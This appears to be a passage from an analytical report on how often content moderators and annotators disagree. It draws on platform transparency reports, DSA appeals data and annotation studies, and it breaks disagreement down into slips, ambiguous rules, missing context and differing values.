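The 2022 document does, however, describe a good source of data on disagreement. To estimate the prevalence of violations, Meta samples views of content from across its platforms and has at least two reviewers label what each view showed, with a third breaking ties. This description is in an appendix that EY did not examine. The share of samples that need a third reviewer is the disagreement rate that an accuracy score leaves out, and it comes from sampled views rather than complaints. The document reports metrics on prevalence, enforcement actions, proactive detection, appeals and restored content, but not the tie-break rate.

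This omission affects the prevalence figure as well. Meta estimated that 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook in that quarter were of hate speech. Suppose two reviewers and a tie-breaker each wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable items in a simple random sample, and that their errors were independent. The first two would agree on about 98% of items. But even if Facebook had no hate speech, the three-person process would still wrongly flag about 0.03% of items, as much as Meta's entire estimate.

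Errors that are too rare to noticeably lower percentage agreement can still greatly change a prevalence estimate. This is no reason to think that Meta's figure is wrong, since real reviewers probably flag far fewer than 1% of holiday photos and recipes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, so a tie-break rate from future samples may no longer describe human reviewers alone.

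### Error rates in Europe's transparency reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. The first reports in a standard format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a template in which platforms report accuracy indicators for automated tools and the number of human moderators.

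Meta's report on Facebook for April to September 2024, which predates the template, also gives an accuracy indicator only for automation. This "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions on content that Meta later reversed, was 7.47% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". It says that it audits human reviewers' decisions too, but the report gives no corresponding rate for them.

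Meta's report listed 2,325 reviewers for Spanish, three each for Estonian and Latvian, and one for Maltese. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* found similar tables in reports by TikTok, X and YouTube, and noted how little capacity there was for smaller languages. Thin staffing slows the work and also makes disagreement hard to measure. Three reviewers form only three pairs to compare, and no comparison is possible for Maltese because the table lists only one reviewer.

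Appeals data do not supply the missing error rates. In those six months, Facebook removed 1,151,054 pieces of content in the EU for hate speech, received 299,485 complaints about those removals and restored 38,171 items in response. That is 13% of the complaints and about 3% of the removals. The true error rate could be higher than either figure, because most removals were never appealed and reviewers can also decide appeals wrongly. Automated systems made 82% of the removals, so many of the reversals probably overruled software rather than a person.

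Counts of restored content are even harder to interpret when they include content restored without an appeal. In the quarter that EY examined, Facebook acted on 25.2 million items of violent and graphic content and restored 6.1 million, although users had appealed only about 3,800. "Restoring" an item can mean removing a warning screen, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company may restore content because it found a problem itself or because circumstances changed. Across all platforms and types of violation, the European Commission reports that companies have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. This figure is useful to someone deciding whether to appeal, but it combines decisions made by people with those made by software, and it counts reversals due to changed circumstances along with corrections of errors.

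TikTok's figures are much more favorable. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for its "moderation systems" in the first half of 2025, a phrase that could refer to people, software or both. For the second half, it reported that automation handled 93.8% of violating content without human review. Social Media Today relayed a precision figure of 97.6% for those automated decisions. Precision is the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, so it excludes violations the platform never acted on.

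A large denominator can make an error rate look tiny. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Reviewers presumably never saw most of that content, and 0.1% of every 100 billion items is 100 million wrongful removals. The rate of wrong verdicts among posts that people judged would be more informative, and would also help readers assess Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting a system's actions can't reveal its errors unless a person evaluates those actions.

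### Appeals Centre Europe on hate speech

The Digital Services Act also allows users to take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has its own experts check whether a decision was consistent with the platform's policies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, includes 1,433 cases in which its experts reviewed content that was reported as hate speech but left up by the platform. They disagreed with the platform in 1,006 cases (70%).

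| Platform | Hate speech reports reviewed | Centre disagreed with leaving content up |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

These figures exclude default decisions, in which the Centre finds for the user because the platform failed to supply the content. Default decisions made up 72% of the Centre's decisions across all disputes, so including them would have made the platforms look far less accurate, even though the Centre had not examined the posts in those cases.

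The 70% overturn rate is compatible with a low error rate. Suppose a platform correctly leaves up 9,800 of 10,000 reported posts and wrongly leaves up the other 200, an error rate of 2%. If campaigners send the Centre 140 of the wrong decisions and 60 of the right ones, the Centre will overturn 70% of the decisions it reviews.

Campaign groups supplied many of the cases. Three groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of those about content that platforms had left up. The Centre sided with the Slovak group, digiQ, in 84% of its cases. But most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. Where no reviewer had reached a verdict, the case showed a failure of detection or staffing rather than a disagreement between reviewers.

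Other cases look too clear to be disagreements about interpretation. After a Champions League match in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many comparing Black footballers to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and overturned Meta's decision in all of them. Meta's rule expressly forbids such comparisons, so a trained reviewer who saw these posts in context would have had little reason to hesitate.

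The Centre overturned 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed (45%), as well as decisions to leave hate speech up. This suggests that it is not simply stricter than the platforms, since a stricter reviewer would overturn few removals. However, the sample is small, and platforms failed to supply the content in about two thirds of removal disputes of all kinds. The missing cases may differ from the ones they sent.

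How often a second reviewer disagrees with the first decision seems to depend a great deal on who the second reviewer is. According to Meta's 2024 report, when people who had reported content on Facebook asked Meta to reconsider leaving it up, Meta removed it in 10% of cases. The Centre, an outside body, disagreed with Facebook in 55% of its cases about content left up. The two samples cover different periods, and people who go to an outside body probably have stronger cases on average, so the gap doesn't measure how differently Meta and the Centre read the rules.

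Some signs do point to real disagreement about the policies, however. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a handful of the campaign groups' cases in which platforms complied. In the rest, platforms either rejected the decision or didn't respond. A rejection could mean that the platform's staff applied the same policy to the same post and reached the opposite verdict, but the Centre counts rejections together with non-responses, which aren't evidence either way.

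## How often trained reviewers agree

Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers apply Twitter's Hateful Conduct policy at the time to each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Agreement among the reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.50.

### Twelve teams and one policy

The 36 annotators worked in teams of three. Eight teams covered one language each, and four covered English-speaking countries. Every team sorted 45,000 tweets into three categories: "hate", which attacks a protected group; "offensive", which is abusive but doesn't target such a group, so the policy allows it; and "neutral". The researchers hid four known positives in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed them had to redo the batch. The remaining disagreement is therefore unlikely to come mainly from annotators not reading the tweets.

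| Team | Hateful tweets in random sample | Kappa: hate, offensive or neutral | Kappa: violent or non-violent hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| French | 0.60% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
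| India | 0.56% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Kenya | 0.20% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Nigeria | 0.17% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| United States | 0.17% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The higher kappa for Turkish than for Spanish doesn't show that Twitter's policy is clearer in Turkish. Each kappa precisely measures agreement among three particular people, because they judged so many tweets together, but it is weak evidence of how well three other speakers of the language would have agreed. One unusually strict annotator could lower the kappa for all 45,000 tweets. The rarity of hate doesn't explain the ranking, since the Spanish sample had more hateful tweets than the German one but a much lower kappa.

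Members of the English team agreed with each other less (0.42) than members of the United States team (0.64), although both teams applied the same policy in the same language. The English team judged tweets from anywhere in the world, while the United States team judged tweets from users who gave a location in the United States. Annotators may agree more when they know the local slang and politics, but this is only a guess because the teams were also made up of different people.

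None of the three-way kappas shows how well annotators agreed on hate itself. Merely offensive tweets are far more common than hateful ones, so a kappa for all three categories mostly reflects how well people separated offensive tweets from neutral ones. A better guide is the number of annotators who flagged each hateful tweet. Tonneau and colleagues give this for 423 tweets that ended up with the "hate" label:

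- All three annotators had flagged 103 of them.
- Two had flagged 151.
- Only one had flagged 169.

A single "hate" verdict could be enough because the annotators discussed any tweet that all three had put in different categories, and the lead researcher checked every tweet with at least one "hate" verdict. So 40% of these labels came from adjudication rather than from a majority of the annotators' first verdicts. The annotators gave 780 "hate" verdicts on the 423 tweets. If one of these verdicts is picked at random, the chance that a randomly picked second annotator of the same tweet also chose "hate" is 59%. Actual agreement on violations is probably lower, since this count leaves out tweets that an annotator flagged as hate but that were finally labelled offensive or neutral.

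### Scams and adult content

Annotators also marked scams and adult content in part of the sample. Across the eight languages, the average kappa for adult content was 0.71, far above the 0.25 for scams. For these two categories, the published counts are complete enough to explain both figures.

Of the 80,000 tweets in the language samples, 955 received a scam flag from at least one annotator, but only 34 received one from all three. For adult content, the counts were 2,037 and 797. When one annotator flagged a scam, another agreed only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for adult content. This difference does not show up in percentage agreement, because any two annotators gave the same verdict on about 99% of tweets in both tasks.

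Scams were rarer (about 0.2% of tweets, against 1.6%), which lowers kappa, but Tonneau and colleagues also consider them harder to label consistently. This seems plausible, because a reviewer can see sexual language in a tweet but has to infer from a line of text and perhaps a link whether the author means to deceive. If so, a policy's subject can affect agreement more than the training does, and a platform that reports one agreement figure for all its rules will hide this.

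### Do people agree more on severe cases?

Tonneau and colleagues write that agreement in their data was highest for the more extreme forms of hate speech, but they don't give a figure. The last column of the table above gives kappas for separating violent from non-violent hate. Two annotators looked only at tweets already labelled "hate" and decided whether each one explicitly called for physical harm or extermination, or made a direct threat. Their kappa averaged 0.67 across languages and 0.49 across countries. These kappas measure how well people can separate threats from other hateful tweets, but not whether they more readily recognise a threat as hate.

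These kappas are also sensitive to small changes in the verdicts. The random language samples contained 706 hateful tweets, of which 60 were violent. The American figure of 0.39 comes from 137 hateful tweets, so a handful of different verdicts would have changed it noticeably.

Ranking offensive material by degree may be harder than deciding whether it is offensive at all. In *HateBR* (2021), a dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.75 for whether a comment was offensive and 0.47 for how offensive it was. On a platform that ties penalties to severity, as Meta does with its tiers, reviewers might therefore agree that a post breaks the rules but disagree about the penalty. The Twitter annotators probably had an easier time with violence because they could look for an "explicit call for physical harm" in the text, which they could not do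 for a degree of offensiveness.

Some evidence suggests that dehumanising language, which Meta puts in its most severe tier, is among the easier kinds of hostility to recognise. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators labelled 100 items for each of six kinds of hostility, using the researchers' codebook rather than a platform's policy. Before any discussion, they agreed on 96% of items for dehumanisation (kappa 0.82), 87% for portraying a group as a threat (0.63) and 85% for scapegoating (0.43). Blaming a group for a problem is harder to distinguish from ordinary political argument than calling people vermin is. However, these results come from only one pair of annotators, who disagreed on just four of the dehumanisation items.

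People may well agree more on severe cases, but the evidence is weaker than a dataset of 1.6 million labels might suggest. Testing the claim properly would require measuring severity independently of agreement, because otherwise researchers risk calling a post extreme because everyone agreed about it.

### Checking a post against a given guideline

Agreement can be much higher when the task is narrower. For *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 28 computer science graduate students built a set of test examples for the 41 hate speech guidelines that Facebook published in November 2022. One student searched existing datasets for posts that matched a guideline, such as the ban on comparing people to filth, and other students then checked whether each post matched. They agreed 89.6% of the time on hateful examples and 91.2% on non-hateful ones, where they judged whether the example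 was related to the guideline.

These students had a much easier job than a moderator. They knew which guideline to apply, and someone had already picked the post because it seemed to fit. A moderator has to work out which of the 41 guidelines applies, if any, and can miss one. The students could also take their time, and several of those who searched for examples asked Google, ChatGPT or their teammates what a guideline meant. One struggled to find posts for the guideline on mocking hate crime victims until teammates suggested searching for "lynching" and "holocaust".

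The students disagreed on about one hateful example in ten. The rate was almost identical for non-hateful examples, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.52 for the hateful examples, compared with 0.81 for the non-hateful ones. If the percentages and alphas come from the same pooled verdicts, about 12% of verdicts on the hateful examples were "no match". There were therefore many disagreements relative to the number of mismatches, and the students agreed less reliably on which examples didn't match than on which did.

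Zheng and colleagues then deleted every example that even one checker had rejected. This is sensible if the aim is a clean test for software, but it removes the posts on which people disagreed. A model's score on the dataset therefore measures how well it handles cases that people found clear.

Reviewers can also reach high agreement on tasks other than matching. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 for 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish, with three annotators per language. Its English annotators reached 0.83, about twice the figure for the English team in the Twitter audit. The annotators made a yes-or-no decision, while the Twitter teams also had to distinguish offensive tweets from neutral ones. The collection may also have had a higher share of hateful tweets than an ordinary day's tweets, which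 would raise kappa.

### Newspaper moderators and crowd workers

*RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) compared professional moderators with members of the public. At the *Rheinische Post*, a large German newspaper, a community manager approves or blocks each comment before it appears. The researchers took 85,000 of these comments, including all 7,141 blocked comments that were short enough for the study. For each comment, they asked five crowd workers whether it was publishable. Workers who rejected a comment also had to choose from seven reasons, such as racism, threats or advertising, which the newspaper's managers had helped to draw up.

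The crowd workers had only a little preparation. They read a briefing and had to get at least 15 of 20 test comments right, and further test questions appeared as they worked. Their alpha was 0.19. On 28,833 comments, about a third of the total, exactly one of the five workers wanted to block the comment. All five wanted to block it in only 419 cases.

The crowd was also stricter than the newspaper. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), a small study of Twitter by Zeerak Waseem, had similarly found that amateur annotators were more likely than experts to label a tweet as hate speech. The experts were feminist and anti-racist activists who knew the subject but weren't trained moderators, so the result has more to do with background knowledge than with learning a platform's rules. Both findings go against the idea that experts simply notice more offences. An expert may also be quicker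 to see that a rude comment isn't hate speech, or that a slur is a joke between friends.

The more crowd workers rejected a German comment, the more likely the newspaper was to have blocked it, so the two groups were at least partly responding to the same things. But the data can't show how often the newspaper's moderators would have agreed with each other, because only one moderator judged each comment.

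Assenmacher and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how consistent the moderators were. They trained models to predict the crowd's majority verdicts and the moderators' decisions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.91 for the crowd and 0.79 for the moderators. Inconsistent moderators would produce this result, but so would moderators who knew things that weren't in the text. The researchers note that the newspaper's staff often know which accounts to watch. They also warn against comparing the two scores directly, since the sets of comments differ.

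### What is known about working moderators

Most of the people in these studies labelled posts for research. Evidence on people who moderate real sites comes mainly from volunteers. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending contentious cases to a panel, found only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators of online communities disagree. One found 23% disagreement in a sample of 222, with a kappa of 0.46, and the other found 13% in a sample of 134.

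Volunteers moderate Reddit's thousands of forums, called subreddits. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 subreddits over five years, and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Disputes often concerned trolling and "brigading", in which users from elsewhere arrive as a group to disrupt a discussion. Both offences depend on the user's intent, which a moderator usually can't see.

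One in seven is close to the 13% in the smaller study, but the two figures measure different things because moderators in a log aren't all asked to judge the same case independently. If a second moderator never sees a removal, or disagrees with it but leaves it in place, the log presumably shows no dispute, so the true rate of disagreement could be much higher. On the other hand, almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision, and a moderator who overrules software isn't necessarily disagreeing with another person.

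Volunteers may also lack detailed rules. *Venire* cites a moderator whose only instruction was to "do whatever you feel makes the [community] better". Two moderators can both follow that instruction and reach opposite decisions.

The Polish site Wykop.pl is much better suited to measuring agreement. According to *BAN-PL* (2023), five of its 14 trained moderators independently judge every item that users report, and the majority decides. Users report between 30,000 and 60,000 items a month, so one month of individual votes would be enough to show how often the moderators split and on which rules. *BAN-PL* gives an average agreement of 0.59 between pairs of annotators, but interprets it as a sign of a gap between Wykop's policy and the guidelines that professional annotators use, so it isn't a safe estimate of how often the five moderators agree.

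Wykop's figures also show how much a moderator's queue differs from a random sample. About 49% of the items that users report comply with the site's rules, so roughly half are violations. That prevalence would raise kappa compared with the Twitter audit, but reported posts probably include more borderline material than random ones, which would make reviewers disagree more often. Without figures from an actual queue, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

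Working moderators can often see the surrounding conversation, while the Twitter annotators judged only the text of each tweet. That context should help with sarcasm and quotations, but it could also create disagreement if one moderator reads the whole thread and another doesn't. Commercial moderators also have far less time per post than most researchers allow, so 0.50, or any other figure from a research project, can't be taken as an estimate of their agreement.

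### Harassment and graphic violence

Harassment is harder to study than hate speech because it often depends on the history between two people. "See you tomorrow" is friendly from a colleague but frightening from a stalker. Studies that show annotators a single comment leave out much of what a moderator would need to know.

The closest evidence comes from *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), in which ten experienced annotators rated the same 50 comments for toxicity and for more specific kinds of abuse. Six of the annotators had worked with subjective material for at least five years, and four for one year.

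| Krippendorff's alpha | Five or more years' experience | One year's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity overall | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Insult | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Threat | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Attack on identity | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Profanity | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Both groups agreed more on threats, identity attacks and profanity than on toxicity in general. Dutta and colleagues discuss a comment that congratulates another user on a "zinger" and calls him an amusing fellow. An annotator could read this as harassment or as harmless sarcasm, and a definition of toxicity does little to help them choose.

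The more experienced group agreed less in every row, but this doesn't show that experience causes disagreement. The groups were tiny, and agreement between them was about as high as one would expect from the agreement within each. The researchers also picked comments to cover different levels of earlier disagreement, so the sample probably had more hard cases than an ordinary comment section. Most importantly, the annotators were rating comments on short scales and explaining their reasons, not deciding whether a comment broke a platform's harassment rule.

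Some higher agreement figures for harassment come from studies in which annotators kept working until they agreed well. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), two annotators coded app reviews in which users complained of sexual harassment by a companion chatbot. They discussed their differences and refined the definitions after each round until kappa consistently reached 0.6. One of them then coded the remaining reviews alone. This is a reasonable way to develop a codebook, but because the annotators had to reach that kappa before they could stop, it doesn't measure how often two trained people agree on first reading.

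None of the studies above gave several trained reviewers a platform's actual rule and the full exchange between the users, then reported agreement separately for threats, repeated unwanted contact and group attacks, as a good study of harassment would.

The evidence on graphic violence is weaker still, since none of these studies measured agreement on violent images or video. The Twitter audit covered only text, even for adult content, where its kappa was relatively high, and Tonneau and colleagues caution that visual material may need a different approach to moderation. Reviewers of violent footage face questions that text doesn't raise, such as whether a blurred wound counts as visible or whether three seconds of gore in a ten-minute news report should put the whole video behind a warning. They also choose between leaving a video up, adding a warning and removing it, so a measure for yes-or-no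 verdicts would miss part of the disagreement. For these reasons, they may not agree as often as people who label tweets do.

### Which results can be compared

| Study and task | Reviewers | Training or experience | Rulebook | Sample | Prevalence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues: hate, offensive or neutral | 3 per tweet | Trained native speakers | Twitter's hate policy | 540,000 tweets, some weighted by engagement | 0.29% hateful in random samples | Kappa 0.50 |
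| Tonneau and colleagues: adult content | 3 per tweet | Same | Study's definition | Part of the same tweets | About 1.6% | Kappa 0.71 |
| Tonneau and colleagues: scams | 3 per tweet | Same | Study's definition | Part of the same tweets | About 0.2% | Kappa 0.25 |
| Zheng and colleagues: does a hateful post fit the guideline? | 1 to 7 per post | Graduate students, shown sample mismatches | One given Facebook guideline | Posts chosen to fit | About 88% judged to fit (implied) | 90%, alpha 0.52 |
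| Assenmacher and colleagues: publishable or not | 5 per comment | Briefing and entry test | Seven reasons for rejection | 85,000 news comments | 8% blocked by the newspaper | Alpha 0.19 |
| Dutta and colleagues: threats | Groups of 6 and 4 | One year or at least five years | Definitions from earlier research | 50 comments | Depends on the selection | Alpha 0.58 and 0.63 |

Only the three rows from the Twitter audit are nearly comparable, because the people, platform and procedure were the same. But the first row has three categories while the others have two, and scams are much rarer than adult content. A better way to compare scams and adult content is the chance that a second annotator confirms a flag, which is 19% for scams and 70% for adult content.

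Training may well account for some of the difference between the German Twitter team's kappa of 0.62 and the German crowd's alpha of 0.19, but the two groups also did different tasks. The Twitter team applied a hate speech policy to tweets, while the crowd decided whether news comments, some of them several times as long as a tweet, were fit to publish for any of seven reasons. Researchers would have to give both groups the same comments and the same rules to find out how much training contributes.

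## Slips, ambiguous rules and differing values

When two reviewers split over a post, what a platform should do depends on why they split. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement over AI safety labels to three sources, which they call operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. In plainer terms:

- A slip is a verdict that departs from the rule because the reviewer misread the item, the rule or the task.
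- Policy ambiguity is wording that allows two careful reviewers to reach different verdicts.
- A value difference is disagreement that comes from differing views of what is harmful.

Missing context is a separate cause of disagreement. Two reviewers who read the rule the same way and share the same values can still differ if the verdict depends on a fact the item leaves out, because each has to guess it.

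The invented post, "They are a plague on this town" above a photo of a migrant shelter, could divide reviewers in all four ways.

| Source | How it could split reviewers of the plague post | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One reviewer reads the caption and overlooks the photo | Training and quality checks |
| Policy ambiguity | The rule names nationality and religion, and reviewers differ on whether that covers migrants | Rewriting the rule |
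| Value difference | One reviewer thinks such language puts people in danger, another thinks residents must be free to complain harshly about a shelter | A decision about whose view counts |
| Missing context | "They" could be the people in the shelter or the protesters outside, and the user's earlier posts would show which | More information |

A remedy for one source of disagreement can fail on another, or hide it. Adding a clause about migrants won't help a reviewer who never looked at the photo. Drilling reviewers on whether the rule covers migrants would probably make them agree on the trainer's reading, but the platform would then have settled an open policy question without writing down the answer.

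### Working out each rater's rules

A label doesn't show which source of disagreement produced it. Researchers could ask people to explain every verdict, but that takes time, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers instead use a person's labels to infer a short list of rules that would produce them.

1. A language model suggests concepts that might bear on safety. For chatbot conversations, these include topics, such as false factual claims, and things that each side does, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: asks a follow-up question".
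2. Another model records which concepts are present in each conversation. The researchers try to keep this step factual. It should establish whether a text mentions a weapon, and leave open whether the mention is harmful.
3. An algorithm looks for a few rules that reproduce one person's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts. If a conversation matches any rule, the prediction is "unsafe", and otherwise it is "safe".
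4. The researchers compare two people by listing the rules that only one of them has. They can also compare a person with a set of rules fitted to experts' labels.

In a second version of the third step, each concept has a weight of zero or more, and a conversation counts as unsafe when the total weight of its concepts is high enough. In both versions, concepts can only count towards "unsafe", so the algorithm can't learn nonsense rules such as "a text is safe if it mentions food".

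Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on language models before applying it to people. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules reflected the difference. They also fitted rules to the ordinary labels of five language models. The rules predicted between 71% and 83% of those labels on texts that hadn't been used to fit them. When the researchers edited texts to remove the content that the rules had identified as unsafe, the rules' predictions matched the models' new labels in most cases.

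The rules capture much of how these models label, but they get about one verdict in five wrong. They may do worse for a person who has labelled only a few hundred items, because an algorithm choosing from many concepts can find combinations that fit such a small sample by luck.

### What raters disagreed about in DICES

DICES is a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 raters rated every conversation, for a total of 43,050 ratings, and safety experts supplied reference labels. The raters judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe, however offensive the user had been. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to each rater's judgments and looked for rules missing from the experts' set.

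Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot replied safely. They appear to have judged the whole exchange. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as an operational failure, which clearer instructions could correct.

Other raters disagreed with the experts about what counts as a safe reply. Some called it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject after an offensive remark, because this left the remark unchallenged. Some also objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question, which can encourage a user to say more about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to ambiguity in the policy, which didn't make clear whether deflecting is enough or how to treat follow-up questions. They add that the objection to deflection had some merit.

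These classifications are plausible, but the fitted rules don't establish them. A rater who marks a conversation unsafe whenever the user is offensive may have misunderstood the task, or she may have understood it and think that a friendly reply to a racist is unsafe. Her labels could be the same in both cases. A rater who believes that chatbots ought to challenge racism might keep calling deflection unsafe even after the instructions said otherwise, which would make it a value difference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to clarify the instructions and ask the same people to label the conversations again. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which annotators disagree and on what, but not why.

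The researchers also compared raters by gender, age, education, and race or ethnicity, and fitted rules to each group's majority verdict. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice. College-educated raters labelled it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

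Oesterling and colleagues say they are not claiming a causal link between demographic identity and views on safety. They also warn against using the group results to predict an individual's views, because everyone belongs to several groups whose results may conflict.

A majority verdict can also exaggerate a small difference between groups. If 52% of Millennials and 48% of older raters thought a reply was unsafe, the two groups would have opposite verdicts even though they differed by only four percentage points. The comparison is therefore better for finding conversations that deserve a closer look than for describing what Millennials believe.

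### Asking the same people twice

Someone with a settled view should give the same verdict when they see the same post again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual crowd workers whether 96 short texts were hateful, then asked them again about the same texts at least two weeks later. Among the 22 people who passed every attention check, the second label matched the first 74.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.49. Half of the texts were switched between English and German the second time, but this didn't make people less consistent.

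Individual scores ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Random guessing would produce about 50%, so the person who scored 20% can't simply have been unsure. Mixing up the two answers in one of the rounds would explain the score, although this person got all eight attention checks right.

Different people gave the same text the same label 64.2% of the time, so they disagreed on about 36% of texts. Individuals disagreed with their own earlier label on about 26%. If people's tendencies stayed the same between the rounds and their second answers didn't depend on remembering the first, individual inconsistency accounted for roughly seven tenths of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences between them accounted for the rest. This rough calculation suggests that much of what looks like a clash of values in such data is individual inconsistency.

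Some texts are so hard to judge that even a careful reviewer may give different verdicts at different times. Abercrombie and colleagues therefore compare, for each text, how much people agree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. If both kinds of agreement are high, the text is straightforward. If people stick to their own verdicts but differ from one another, they probably have settled and opposing views, and the researchers call the text subjective. If both kinds of agreement are low, the text is ambiguous or difficult.

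This can separate settled disagreement from wavering, but it can't show whether the disagreement comes from differing values or an ambiguous rule. If one reviewer has decided that the invented rule covers migrants and another has decided that it doesn't, the first will remove the plague post every time and the second will leave it up every time, whatever they think of migration.

The crowd workers were also doing descriptive labelling, with a one-sentence definition of hateful language and two examples. Trained reviewers may be much more consistent with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues know of only one self-agreement figure from a similar task, a kappa of 0.89 for closely supervised experts who labelled abusive language. If moderators are that consistent, more of their disagreement with each other must come from lasting differences in how they read the rules or what they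 consider harmful.

### What discussion can settle

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, recorded in unusual detail how they resolved disagreements. Two of the researchers labelled all 4,000 posts in their dataset, ModerationBench, which come from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own definitions. They began with a pilot of 100 posts, discussed every disagreement, and wrote a codebook with decisions for borderline cases.

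In the main round, the two annotators first labelled 1,000 randomly drawn posts and disagreed on 31. That is a small share of the sample, but more than the roughly 27 posts that ended up labelled "unsafe". The annotators settled 21 of the disagreements by discussion, refining their guidelines as they went, and a third annotator decided the other ten.

The split between the 21 and the ten doesn't reliably separate slips and unclear guidelines from value differences. People can change their minds in a discussion because they had missed a detail, because they agree on a convention for similar cases, or because they are tired of arguing. The guidelines were refined, which suggests that at least some of the 21 exposed gaps in the codebook. In the other ten cases, the third annotator's vote settled the label, but why the first two disagreed remains unknown.

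The annotators left later disagreements to a third person instead of trying to settle them by discussion. That person decided all 163 disagreements over posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, and all 120 over similar posts that it had left unlabelled. The annotators agreed on all 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and government bodies.

Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of those categories, but missing context may also have contributed. They judged each post without the surrounding conversation, and they note that whether a reply is rude can depend on the thread. None of the annotators was a professional moderator, so experienced staff might have disagreed about different posts.

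Reddit moderators can overrule each other. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory decisions by two human moderators and found that the second moderator had, on average, 51 days more experience than the first. They conclude that experts were correcting less experienced colleagues, which would make many of these disagreements slips that training could remedy. But the researchers treat the last decision as the correct one, so a senior moderator who merely had different values and more authority would also appear to be correcting a mistake. An average gap of 51 days is also small for a group whose start dates span 13 years.

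### Disagreement within the affected communities

If a difference in values requires deciding whose view counts, one natural answer is to ask the people the language targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether those people agree with one another. They studied three slurs, used against gay people, Black people and women, that some members of each group have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. Annotators from the targeted group labelled 100 posts for each slur, saying whether each post should count as hate speech if its author belonged to the group and whether it should if the author didn't.

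Krippendorff's alpha never exceeded 0.33 on any question. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for reporting a post by a member of the group. For reporting a post by an outsider, it was 0.24 and 0.25 for two of the slurs and −0.06 for the slur against Black people. Alpha would be near zero even if almost everyone wanted to report almost every post, so the negative figure doesn't necessarily mean that annotators were deeply divided.

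Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why people in the same community might differ. One trans interviewee didn't use the anti-gay slur in a reclaimed way because they felt it belonged more to gay men. Others said their sense of what was acceptable had changed when they went to college or moved between communities. A platform that recruited a few members of each group would rely on whichever experiences those members happened to have had.

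Some of the disagreement came more from missing context than from differing values. Annotators saw only the text of a post, so they had to make assumptions about its author, and their verdicts varied with those assumptions. One reader associated a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

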